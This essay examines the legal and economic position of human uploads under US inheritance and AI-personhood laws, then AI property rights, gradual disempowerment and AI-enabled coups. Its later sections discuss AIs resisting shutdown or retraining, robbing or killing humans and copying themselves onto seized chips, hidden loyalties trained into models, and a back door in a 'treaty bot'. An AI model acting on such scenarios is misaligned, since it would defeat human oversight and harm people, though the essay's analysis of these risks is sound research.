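Uploads would need to own property before they could buy a data centre or even pay their host. Suppose a novelist has a house worth $400,000, shares worth $600,000 and two adult children. A company destroys her brain to scan it and starts running the upload a week later. The upload has the novelist's memories and asks for her house back. No court has heard such a case, but existing American law suggests that the upload would lose at almost every stage.

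### The novelist is dead and her children inherit

In most American states, a person is dead once either their circulation and breathing or their entire brain has irreversibly stopped working. A destructive scan ends all of these. The legal tests are about the organs, and the scan has cut the novelist's brain into slices, though her upload's lawyer could argue that the brain's functions have merely moved to a data centre. If she was alive when the scan began, the technicians might face a murder charge even if she had consented, because a victim's consent is no defence. The first lawful scans would therefore probably follow a natural death. Hanson's volunteers, who are scanned at the peak of their careers, would have to wait for legislators to change the law.

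An executor then pays the novelist's debts and taxes and hands the rest to the people named in her will, or to her closest relatives if she left no will. Leaving everything "to my upload" would probably fail, as leaving a house to a dog would, because only a legal person (someone or something that can hold legal rights and duties) can own property. Her children would most likely inherit. They could spend the money on their mother's upload but would have no duty to, and they might lose the money in a divorce or bankruptcy.

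Even a living person can find it hard to reverse a legal death. In 2013 Donald Miller, who had disappeared in the 1980s, appeared before an Ohio judge, who told him he was still legally dead. State law allowed three years to challenge a death ruling, and he had missed the deadline. An uploaded person would have a weaker case than Miller, because nobody doubted that he was alive and was the same man.

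### A file on somebody else's disks

The host owns the disks that hold the scan, but American law has no general rule about who owns the information on them. Contracts mostly settle who may use it. Privacy law would do little to protect the uploaded person. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't cover the dead. American medical privacy rules cover them for fifty years, but bind mainly doctors, hospitals and insurers. If a thief copied or deleted the upload, prosecutors could charge him with a computer crime, but the law would treat the host as the victim.

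The television series *Upload* shows where this situation could end. Marinotti and Lubin (2021), in *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, point out that the fictional host, Horizen, sells living customers a simulation of someone they loved, so the upload is the product rather than the customer. A dead person whom nobody pays for is neither, and Horizen deletes them. The human rights activists in the series campaign for universal access to uploading, rather than for the rights of people who have already uploaded.

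Nathan, the main character, accepts Horizen's terms of service while dying on a hospital trolley, giving up his legal personhood, his property and his right to sue. Marinotti and Lubin think Californian courts would uphold such terms. A court there can refuse to enforce a take-it-or-leave-it contract only if the weaker party was under pressure and the terms are also overly harsh or one-sided. A judge who didn't regard uploads as people would see nothing harsh in how the host treated them.

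The host's position is probably weaker than this suggests. California courts judge a contract's fairness as of the day it was made, and on that day the novelist was alive and had a lot to lose. Her executor could argue that the terms were unfair to her. But the executor might be one of the children who inherited the house, and winning would only cancel the contract, leaving the host with no duty to run the upload.

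If the upload wrote a new novel and US officials regarded the upload as software, nobody would own the copyright and anyone could print the book. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, and a federal appeals court upheld that requirement in 2025 in a case about a picture made by an AI. Other countries might favour the host. Marinotti and Lubin cite a Shenzhen court that in 2020 gave Tencent the rights in stories written by Dreamwriter, an AI the company had created.

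An American host might not need the copyright, because it would have the only manuscript. *Law of the cloud* describes a similar imbalance between ordinary users of online storage and the companies that provide it. Copyright owners can control their works only by legal means, while the companies can also use contracts and software to decide who sees them. The upload might even infringe copyright by retyping a chapter of one of her old books from memory, because her children would own the rights to the book for seventy years after their mother's death.

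### State laws on AI and personhood

Several American states have gone further and passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, often in response to campaigns that were not about AI. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a Washington bill that followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. The bill also covered AI, weather and astronomical objects.

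In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny AI legal personhood. The law, which is in force, says that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood" (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023). Its sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026).

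**North Dakota** took a milder approach. The original bill would have prohibited personhood even for corporations, but legislators reduced it to a definition. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* defines "person" as a term that "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The definition took effect on 12 April 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023). Liebman notes that it governs how to read "person" in the state's statutes and doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood.

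**Utah** has had the strictest of these laws since May 2024. Under Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), courts, the legislature, local councils and agencies that make rules "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or ten other categories. The ban includes the kind of personhood that companies have. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, called the law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), and The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the case was still pending.

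Tennessee adopted a similar law in April 2026, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy summarises as clarifying that "person" excludes AI, algorithms, hardware, machines and "a software program". The sponsors' reasons, given in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), included companies appointing robots as chief executives and people trying to enter chatbots as candidates for office.

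**Ohio** has only a bill, but the bill covers property in the most detail. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. They could not marry, manage a company, or own land, bank accounts or intellectual property. Anything an AI system generated or managed would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. Representative Thad Claggett, who sponsored the bill and chairs the House committee that handles AI, said in November 2026 that none of the eight AI bills before his committee was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators had until mid-December to pass them before they lapsed with the session.

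Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March. It seems to have stalled, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) names a law about schools as one of the state's few AI measures and quotes the House bill's sponsor hoping to revive some of his ideas.

### Would these laws cover an uploaded human?

No court has applied any of these definitions to an upload, so these answers are interpretations. Tennessee's law is the easiest to apply because an upload runs as a software program, so she would not be a "person" even if nobody called her an AI.

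Ohio's bill would probably cover her too. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. Her lawyer could argue that an emulation reproduces a mind's internal causes rather than merely simulating its behaviour, but a judge would have to read "simulating" very narrowly to agree. Claggett told News From The States that courts should be able to blame the human who did wrong, not a machine "that somebody hid behind", and the upload would say that she is the human. But he also distinguishes people, whom he believes God made in his own image, from synthetic minds of any quality.

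Under the Ohio bill, an uploaded person could not own her house or a novel she wrote after uploading. The novel would belong to her host, or perhaps to the company that scanned her, since several companies might count as "responsible". Owners would also have to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI whose outputs could affect people's welfare or property, so a host that let its uploads run their own affairs might be negligent.

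Idaho, North Dakota and Utah don't define AI. Nobody designed the novelist's mind, so she may not be an AI in the ordinary sense. A judge could still call her file an inanimate object, or look for guidance elsewhere in state law. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes Idaho's abortion statute, which defines a fetus as "an individual organism of the species Homo sapiens". An upload wouldn't fit that definition because it isn't an organism, even though it has human memories.

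Utah's law lists eleven things that can't be legal persons. That is narrower than its sponsor suggested when he told senators that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". The law defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but the definition matters only for the last item on the list, which covers other members of a "taxonomic domain", a biological category. If an upload fell outside the whole list, the law would not stop a judge from recognising her as a legal person, but the judge would still need a reason to do so.

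Legal theory could easily accommodate uploads as legal persons. On the orthodox view, as Liebman describes it, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, and ships, cities and corporations already qualify. On a rival view, personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties, so legislators could let uploads own property without letting them vote. They would first have to repeal or amend the present bans. The Regulatory Review found that none of the state laws or bills it surveyed has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. It suggests making such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them.

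### Trusts, companies and living originals

The novelist could try to get around these problems before her scan by arranging for somebody else to hold her property.

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who could sue if the holder disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Revival trust | A trustee, such as a bank | Another beneficiary, or an enforcer she chose in advance |
| Company | The company, under its managers | Its shareholders or members |
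| Non-destructive scan | The living novelist | Nobody on the upload's behalf |

In a trust, a trustee owns property but has to use it for a beneficiary, who can sue if the trustee doesn't. Some people who have signed up for cryonics, which means being frozen after death in the hope of revival, use trusts to leave money to themselves. Antonio Regalado reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2006 that David Pizer, who ran a resort in Arizona, had arranged for a trust to manage about $10 million in land and shares until someone revived him.

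The novelist would put her house and shares into the trust while she was alive, so they would not be part of the estate her children inherit. The trustee would invest the money and pay her once someone she had chosen certified that she was back. She should specify whether returning as an upload counts. Traditional rules ended most private trusts within about a century, but many states have relaxed them, and Utah now allows a thousand years. A Utah trustee could therefore manage her money for centuries, but a Utah court could still refuse to recognise her when she tried to claim it.

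If the trustee paid himself large fees, or decided that the upload wasn't really her, she could not sue him unless the law recognised her. For pet trusts, a court can solve this problem by letting a human enforce the trust for the animal. In a message archived by Political Emails, the Nonhuman Rights Project argues that Utah already treats pets as legal persons for this limited purpose. The novelist could appoint an enforcer who could sue or replace the trustee, but many states limit such trusts to 21 years unless they benefit an animal or a charity. The enforcer would also need successors whom she had never met. Naming her children as backup beneficiaries would let them sue, but they would get more if nobody ever revived her.

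A company can own a house for as long as it exists, and Idaho's ban spares business entities that state law recognised before July 2022. But the upload can't hold the company's shares if she isn't a legal person, and under Ohio's bill she couldn't be a director or manager. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that people could set up a company with no members and a founding agreement that requires it to follow a computer program's decisions. The upload could be that program. In many states, however, a limited liability company dissolves if it goes 90 days without a member. The company would also have no member to sue its human agents if they ignored her. A trust could own the shares instead, but then she would depend on the trustee again.

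A non-destructive scan would avoid the question of whether the novelist had died. The living novelist would keep the house and could pay the host, sue it or move the upload elsewhere. As long as she cared about the upload, she might protect it much better than a trustee would. But the upload would have no claim on her, even though both remember earning the money. The novelist could remarry, develop dementia or decide that the hosting bill was too high. When she died, her children would still inherit unless she had set up a trust.

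### Two uploads and one estate

Suppose the law did let uploads inherit, and the host started two copies from the same scan. Both would remember buying the house, and neither would have a better claim to the $1 million. If they split it, each would get $500,000, which was just enough to live on forever in the earlier examples. If there were three copies, each would get about $333,000 and run out of money after 28 years.

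Now suppose Beth makes three copies of herself. Dividing the estate by head would reward her for copying and leave Ada only $200,000. A custodian AI that divided computing power by head would create the same incentive. When a dead child's share passes to grandchildren, many wills and statutes already divide the estate by family branch, so that a large family gets no more than a small one. Under this rule, Ada would keep $500,000, and Beth and her copies would get $125,000 each. A host could still cheat by starting more copies from the original scan. A court could count only copies that an existing upload had agreed to, but the evidence of that agreement would probably come from the host's own records.

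The essay *3. Uploading* proposes that a person and their uploads share one vote and one set of human rights, even when the original survives. The living novelist would therefore have to share her vote with her upload. The essay doesn't say how they would share it. One model is Delaware's default rule for company shares with several owners. The majority decides how to vote all the shares, and if the owners are evenly divided, each side votes half. Under this rule, Beth and her three copies could outvote Ada and control the whole vote. Giving Ada half a vote and the other four an eighth each would prevent that.

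Money and votes can be divided among copies, but some rights can't. If Ada and Beth shared a single right to life, a host could delete Beth and claim that nobody had lost anything because Ada was still running. That might be plausible a minute after the copying, but after twenty years Beth would have friends and memories of her own, and Ada would be more like a twin sister. A better rule would divide the property and the vote that existed before the copying, but fully protect every copy from deletion, torture and theft. Governments would then have to decide whether a copy that nobody could afford to run had a right to run anyway.

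A reader of the essay objected that even democracies have never applied "one person, one vote" to everyone. Uploads might win the right to own property long before the right to vote, and would then pay taxes to a government they couldn't help choose.

### What she could do with the title

Suppose the novelist's upload won all these arguments. She would own the house and shares. She could hire a lawyer, pay a second host to keep a backup, and employ a guard who would lose his wages if she disappeared. She could sign contracts in her own name and sue her host if it broke them. A court could fine the host or send officers into its building. If the host went bankrupt, its creditors would have no claim to her savings.

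None of this would keep the machine running during the lawsuit. A host that expected to lose could pause her before she gave evidence. Deadlines for suing are often only a few years. The law extends many of them for children and people who lack mental capacity, but a judge would have to decide whether a paused upload qualified. She would also need somebody outside to notice that she had stopped, so before uploading she could authorize a friend or a law firm to go to court if her regular check-ins ended.

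Even then, the judge would have to know whether the upload on the screen was the one who had complained. The host could have restored a copy from before the dispute, who remembered owning the house but had no complaint. An independent inspector with access to the machines could check for this, but the court would need officers able to force the host to let the inspector in.

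## Whether owners would keep their property once AI does the work

AI systems may one day carry out court orders. If they also ran the companies and guarded the data centres, even an owner with perfect legal title would depend on them to honour it. Most writers on whether owners would keep their property consider people in general, but the answer may differ between biological owners and uploads.

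Suppose Nora and her brother Tom each own $1 million of shares in the same fund, which holds land, chip factories and data centres. Nora still lives in her body. Tom is an upload in a country whose law treats him as a person. Neither has a job, because using AI is cheaper for any work they could do.

### Fear of being next

In 1994 Hanson asked what would stop uploads from refusing to repay their loans and seizing everyone else's wealth. He compared them to short people, who could in theory kill all the tall people. He thought short people don't do this because some of their best friends are tall, and because nobody knows where the killing would end once it started, since blond people might be next. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners, he advised people to live, work and trade with uploads instead of banishing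 them to "space, the seas, or the attic". A footnote applies the same argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

Hanson's advice would be hard to follow once AI did all the work. Nora and Tom would both live apart from the AIs. Tom would also live apart from Nora's neighbours, because his surroundings would be simulated.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi relies on the fear of being next, but not on friendships. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to own property, sign contracts and refuse work, so that they would have something to lose in a revolt. His example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in private wealth. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then expect to be robbed too, and would stop working and investing. An AI doesn't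 need to feel fear for this to work, as long as it plans ahead and wants to keep what it owns.

Assadi's evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state took over industry without compensation and seized grain from peasants. In a 2026 interview on episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must account for some of the collapse.

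Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that Alaskans do useful work and closely resemble other Americans, whereas AIs that did all the work could agree to rob only those who did none. Assadi answered that the weakest AIs would also become useless as better ones arrived, and would want to keep their savings. A rule that allowed robbing the useless would therefore threaten them and anyone else who might become useless.

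Filan then imagined AIs so good that nothing could ever replace them, which did 60% of the work while weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the weaker ones might go on strike if they saw people lose their property. Filan replied that the best AIs could kill the strikers and run copies of themselves on the strikers' computers. Assadi suggested that the strikers could destroy their own data centre first, and that an economy that needed small, cheap AIs for repetitive jobs would have to build them again.

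This exchange is more worrying for Tom than for Nora, because whoever deleted Tom could run an AI on his chips the same day, while someone who killed Nora would gain little from her body.

People's treatment of animals is also awkward for Assadi's argument, because we slaughter pigs without worrying that a more capable AI might follow our example. Assadi said that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian, but he replied that pigs don't observe any rule against killing. He also said that most people have never thought about AI this way, whereas AIs will know from the start that better ones are coming.

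### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have property and contracts, but for a different reason. They treat humans and human-level AIs as two players in a game. Under present law, a company can switch off or retrain any AI it owns. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. So the AI has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down.

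The game looks like this, with invented numbers. Each cell shows the humans' payoff, then the AI's.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans and the AI face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI stays peaceful, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking back and 0 by staying peaceful. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. Both attack and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both stayed peaceful.

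Salib and Goldstein consider several ways to avoid conflict between people and AI, and reject most of them. Threatening an AI with punishment adds little if it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off gives the AI only what it takes away from people, and nobody could credibly promise to respect that right once AI became more capable. A treaty not to destroy each other would also fail, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach.

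Small contracts are different, because ordinary courts can enforce them and both sides gain. People might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease, and then make thousands more such deals. Suppose all this future trade is worth 7 to each side. Peace then gives each side 10, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives only 4 because it ends the trade. With these numbers, each side does best by staying peaceful if it expects the other to do the same, but it still does better to attack if it expects an attack.

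Peace in this example requires trade worth more than 1 to each side. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep selling their labour for longer than many think, partly because of comparative advantage. But Barnett's objection that such work might pay very little applies here too. Nora and Tom could sell land or chips instead, but this would do less to keep the peace, because an AI that won a war would get the land and chips anyway.

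### What would have to be true

Assadi's argument can hold even if people are not useful, provided that AIs would lose more than they would gain by replacing the present property rules. He considers three rules that might replace them.

In the first case, one AI owns everything. An AI that didn't need anyone else wouldn't have to worry about the precedent it set by taking their property. One AI could get this far ahead if AI improved its own software very quickly. That depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above one, better software adds research effort faster than further progress requires it, and improvement speeds up. If r is below one, improvement slows down. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that r has exceeded one in recent years, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. He puts the chance of runaway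 improvement at only 5 to 10%, because there would be no time to build more chips or collect much new data from outside.

Under the second, only AIs that cooperate extremely well own property. Assadi doubts that different AIs could act as one. Even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when each has secrets or can't commit itself to future actions. The AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. Assadi also points out that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't rob him. But the seller is protected by police and courts that don't belong to Amazon.

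The third rule would allow all AIs, but no humans, to own property. Assadi expects alliances to include both humans and AIs, unless people give AIs a common grievance by treating them as slaves.

It isn't obvious which side of that line Tom would be on. On AXRP, Filan counted a digital copy of a person as human, and Assadi thought such a copy could receive upgrades much as an AI could, which might keep it useful. Filan doubted this, since engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade but nobody designed the brain. Tom would have one advantage over Nora, because a potential business partner could test a copy of him. Assadi said he would like to simulate a possible partner in a thousand situations to see whether he would commit fraud. Such a test might make Tom unusually easy to trust, but it would also reveal the worst terms he would accept.

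Assadi guessed on the podcast that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10% even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, so he shares the company's interest in optimistic predictions about life after work.

### Peoples who met a stronger power

Stronger societies have often robbed weaker ones, and Filan asked on AXRP why AIs would be different. Assadi answered that conquerors rarely took everything. After Spain conquered Mexico, it brought the Aztec royal family into the Spanish nobility because this made the country easier to run. The royal family of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule. The Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until a nobleman, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

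These cases are less comforting than they sound, because the conquerors needed the people they spared. Aztec nobles could help govern, and Chinese farmers could pay taxes every year. Nora and Tom have nothing to offer except their shares. Owners who keep their property through one change of rulers may also lose it in the next, as Hyderabad's royal family lost its lands in 1948, after the British left.

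Assadi discusses the Cherokees at more length. President Thomas Jefferson wanted American Indians to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land and sell the rest under pressure. The Cherokees adopted it and set up a government much like the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson broke the treaties and expelled them. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and fought harder.

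If Assadi is right, the United States robbed the Cherokees against its own interests, so AIs might rob people even if they would lose by it. He blames Jackson's racism and the failure to police the settlers, and says that an AI that saw people as Jackson saw the Cherokees would be dangerous whatever the law said.

Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of robbing people, and that after the first robbery the others would have less reason to hold back. If a hundred AIs acted independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would start. Caplan's calculation about uploads gave the same figure, and both calculations used invented numbers. Assadi found the possibility "somewhat concerning", but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

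Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything may have benefited the takers. British settlers killed most of the island's Aboriginal people in the nineteenth century, and the colony sent the survivors to a penal settlement. The gap in technology was enormous, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Assadi argues that AI would be different because he expects humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a long time before the gap between them grows so wide. This is plausible if AI improves slowly, but if the gap opened in a few years, humans and AIs would have had little time to come to depend on the same courts and markets.

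### How the landed aristocracy lost its place

Owners can also lose power without anyone taking their property. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of Europe's capital and ran most of its governments. Within two centuries they had become a minor force in most industrial countries, in some cases without a political revolution, even though they had seemed well placed to own the factories and railways too.

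One reason is that the new wealth took new forms. A landlord who kept his fields missed the growth in steel and railways, and even one who bought shares in every large company of his day would have missed the ones founded later. Nora and Tom's fund has the same weakness, because an AI that starts a business needing little outside money has no reason to sell the fund a share.

Landlords also knew what a field could yield, so they could charge a farmer nearly all of it in rent. They didn't know what a cotton mill on the same land would earn, so the mill owner kept much of the profit. People who lent capital to AIs would be at least as ignorant of what the AIs could earn with it.

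Small losses add up when the economy grows quickly. If existing owners' share of all wealth shrank by 1% in each round of investment, it would halve after about 69 rounds. If newcomers took half of that share each round, existing owners would have only about 3% of their original share left after five rounds. Assadi accepts that something like this will happen. He expects AIs to earn more than people, invest their wages and eventually own most property.

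A smaller share of the economy doesn't have to mean a worse life. Many heirs of the European nobility are still rich, although they are the ones whose families survived revolutions and land reforms. Even those with modest fortunes have better medicine than their ancestors did. Nora could likewise own a tiny part of a vastly richer economy and live very well. Tom might not, because the AIs overtaking him would also bid for his chips.

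Shareholders also have little control over managers, who know far more about the business. That gap in knowledge would widen if the managers were AIs that worked too fast for any owner to follow. Owning shares in an AI company doesn't give anyone direct access to the AI's instructions, which executives and engineers write, though some people hope such shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. The instructions may well tell the AI to obey the law and the company's board, and a chief executive who wanted to change them secretly would need a lot of help. Even so, an AI that respected every contract might persuade Nora and Tom to sign one that gave away everything they owned.

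### Governments that no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over society without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in technology. Present trends and incentives might be enough if they gradually shifted more work and decisions to AI.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explains why governments might let this happen. Throughout history, elites have needed everyone else to work, invent and fight. Rich countries built welfare states partly to head off revolution. If AI and robots could do the work and the fighting, elites would have a reason to undo public education and no reason to pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Carvalho calls this unlikely but possible, and proposes strict competition policy and changes to political institutions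 to prevent it.

Companies would also have less reason to listen, because a firm without human workers can't face a strike, and one that sells mainly to other firms run by AI has little to fear from a boycott.

If Carvalho is right, shares would offer less protection than they seem to. A share is an entry in a register, and it pays only because courts can punish a company that ignores it. A government that didn't need Nora or Tom might stop funding those courts, or let cases wait for years. Nora could at least join a protest outside the courthouse, but Tom would need robots or friends with bodies to do the same.

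*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, people would keep some bargaining power. But Assadi's argument also relies mainly on continued progress, since an AI that expects no successor has less reason to fear becoming useless. Owners would therefore be in the worst position if progress stopped just after AI had taken over all the work. Assadi's speculative answer is that fashions would change even if technology stopped improving, so an AI that excelled at making one year's popular bracelet might find no buyers for it the next.

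### If property survives and inequality hardens

Owners might also keep everything, and nobody else could ever catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* replies to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge that makes this prediction. Once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody would be able to get rich by working. If everyone had equally good AI advisers, everyone would earn the same rate of return. A person with $1 million would stay twenty times as rich as a person with $50,000 forever, and the largest fortunes would belong to those who had owned the right shares when AI took over. Even the poor might live well, as in a much richer and more unequal Norway.

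Astral Codex Ten gives eight reasons to doubt this, the first of which is that AI may kill everyone. The objection it takes most seriously is that governments could tax wealth. Voters who tolerate rich founders now might feel differently about immortal owners who did nothing. A tax that pushed the return on wealth below the growth rate of the economy would shrink old fortunes as a share of total wealth. This requires governments that control AI and still answer to voters. The essay therefore suggests that the White House ask AI companies now to make their systems obey the government over the company. Carvalho doubts that governments would keep answering to voters.

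The same tax could ruin Tom. A yearly tax of 2% on his wealth would cut a 4% return to 2%. That would double the savings he needs to live on forever from $500,000 to $1 million, which is all he has. An exemption for small savings would protect him if voters wrote it with uploads in mind.

Astral Codex Ten also expects inequality between generations. Suppose investments grew a thousandfold in one year and everybody received $50,000. Someone who invested half would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next payment. People born a thousand years later would start far behind both. Settling space might soften the effect, since the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and there are only about 3,000 billionaires. A billionaire who wanted to fill a planet would have to attract settlers, perhaps by offering a better life than they could get elsewhere.

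The last of the eight replies is uploading itself. A basic income might buy enough computing for any virtual world a person wanted. Poor and rich uploads could live in separate worlds, which might end envy, but the rich could still own the computers that both worlds ran on.

### What separates Nora from Tom

Nora's body gives her some power that doesn't come from her shares. She can occupy her house, grow food or hide. Assadi points out that weak groups can inflict serious losses on a conqueror even when they lose, as insurgents do, and Nora and her neighbours could damage power lines or factories. This might achieve little against a very capable AI, and Assadi is not at all optimistic about people who attack AIs. Tom could probably damage only the machines he ran on. He might risk that if he had a backup elsewhere, but his host could pause or rewind him first.

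Nora can also visit the land and data centres that her fund supposedly owns. She might not understand the AI's accounts, but she would notice if a building was missing. Tom gets all his information about his investments through his host. He could ask Nora to look for him, but her answer would also reach him through his host.

The most important difference is that Nora can complain more safely than Tom. If the AI that manages the fund cheats her, she can sue it and stay alive while she waits for a ruling. Tom could sue too, but if the same AI runs his computer, it could switch him off before the judge rules. He could reduce this risk by having one company run his computer and another manage his investments, though both might use the same AI.

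Tom would also suffer more than Nora from losing part of his property. Assadi thinks a war between people and AIs could end with people keeping some of their property, and he considers such a war much more likely if AIs have no rights. Suppose everybody lost 60% of what they owned in the peace settlement. Nora would have $400,000 left and could move somewhere cheap, grow some of her food or share a house with friends. Tom's remaining $400,000 would keep him running for about 41 years at his normal speed.

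## Powerful people with conflicting values

Nora and Tom had to worry about AI systems with goals of their own. Suppose instead that AI does exactly what people tell it to, but only a few people can give it orders. They control the robots, factories and data centres, and everyone else has uploaded. What happens to the uploads then depends on what these rulers want and how they settle their disagreements.

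### How so few could hold so much

Nobody has ever seized a country alone. It takes soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the soldiers paid, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

A head of state could seize power openly, by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Somebody inside an AI company could do it secretly, by training its models to serve him while they appear to serve their customers. Companies already use AI to help build new AI, so a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation of models to the next and end up in the systems that armies buy. A small group might also get exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons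 and planning. The plotters would not need to control every robot, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country when the rest of the army did not intervene.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, to check models for hidden loyalties, and to share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time, so the AI might end up in power instead of them.

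If the AI did stay obedient, a coup would produce one ruler in one country. The world might have two or three rulers if rival countries had similar coups, or if the plotters turned against each other afterwards.

### What each ruler wants

Two hypothetical rulers, Leila and Oskar, each control half of all physical resources. Leila wants to live for ever in a palace by the sea with the people she loves. Her values are easily satisfied, because one per cent of all resources would give her everything she wants and more would add nothing. Oskar's values are scale-hungry. He wants to build as many temples to his god as he can, and the billionth matters as much to him as the first.

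Let r be the share of resources a ruler ends up with, and let v be how good the result is by that ruler's standards, where 1 is the best possible.

Leila: v = 100r up to r = 0.01, and v = 1 above that

Oskar: v = r

Most people have some wants of each kind. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill from the AI research group Forethought, models such a person with the formula U = f(x) + y, where x is what she gets for herself and y is what she gets for the wider world. The function f rises steeply at first and then levels off, while each addition to y counts the same however much she already has. Someone on a modest income therefore spends nearly everything on herself. Once she is extremely rich, another palace adds almost nothing, and most of what she still wants is scale-hungry. Leila could become more like Oskar just by getting her palace. Moorhouse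 and MacAskill also think that reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI might lead many more people to scale-hungry values.

### Fighting or sharing

If Leila and Oskar go to war, each has an even chance of winning, and the fighting destroys 20% of all resources. The winner takes the remaining 80%. To Leila, 80% is as good as everything, so war is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. To Oskar, it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If they agree that she keeps 1% and he takes 99%, the deal is worth 1 to her and 0.99 to him. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues more generally that rivals with different values can each expect more from a compromise than from a fight for everything.

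The rulers could still reach this agreement if both seriously overestimated their chances of winning a fight. Suppose each is 95% sure of winning. Leila would still rather have 0.95% of resources than fight, and Oskar would still settle for 76%, which leaves about 23% to bargain over.

Now suppose Leila no longer wants the palace and instead wants to plant gardens on as many planets as possible, valuing each one equally. War is then worth 0.4 to both of them, and an even split is worth 0.5. By splitting, they gain only what the war would have destroyed, so overconfidence can now lead to war. If each thinks they have a 65% chance of winning, war seems to be worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, and both will choose it over an even split. They could compare forces first, but each would have a reason to exaggerate their strength.

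They might do better by finding one use of resources that suits them both, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "hybrid good". An example from Moorhouse and MacAskill is a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which would please people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom. Suppose Oskar considers a temple in a garden 80% as good as a plain temple, and Leila considers it 80% as good as a plain garden. If they fill the galaxy with temple gardens, each gets 0.8.

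| What Leila and Oskar want | Value of war to each | Agreement | Value of agreement to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A palace; temples | 0.5; 0.4 | 1% and 99% | 1; 0.99 |
| Gardens; temples | 0.4; 0.4 | Half each | 0.5; 0.5 |
| Gardens; temples, with temple gardens possible | 0.4; 0.4 | Temple gardens everywhere | 0.8; 0.8 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that rulers who want as much as possible of what they value would often be so lucky, because the best use of resources by each ruler's values is likely to be very specific. Having similar values may even make things worse. If Leila wanted temples to a different god, she and Oskar would agree that worship is important, but no building would serve them both. Each would gain more from trading with a gardener.

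### What the uploads get

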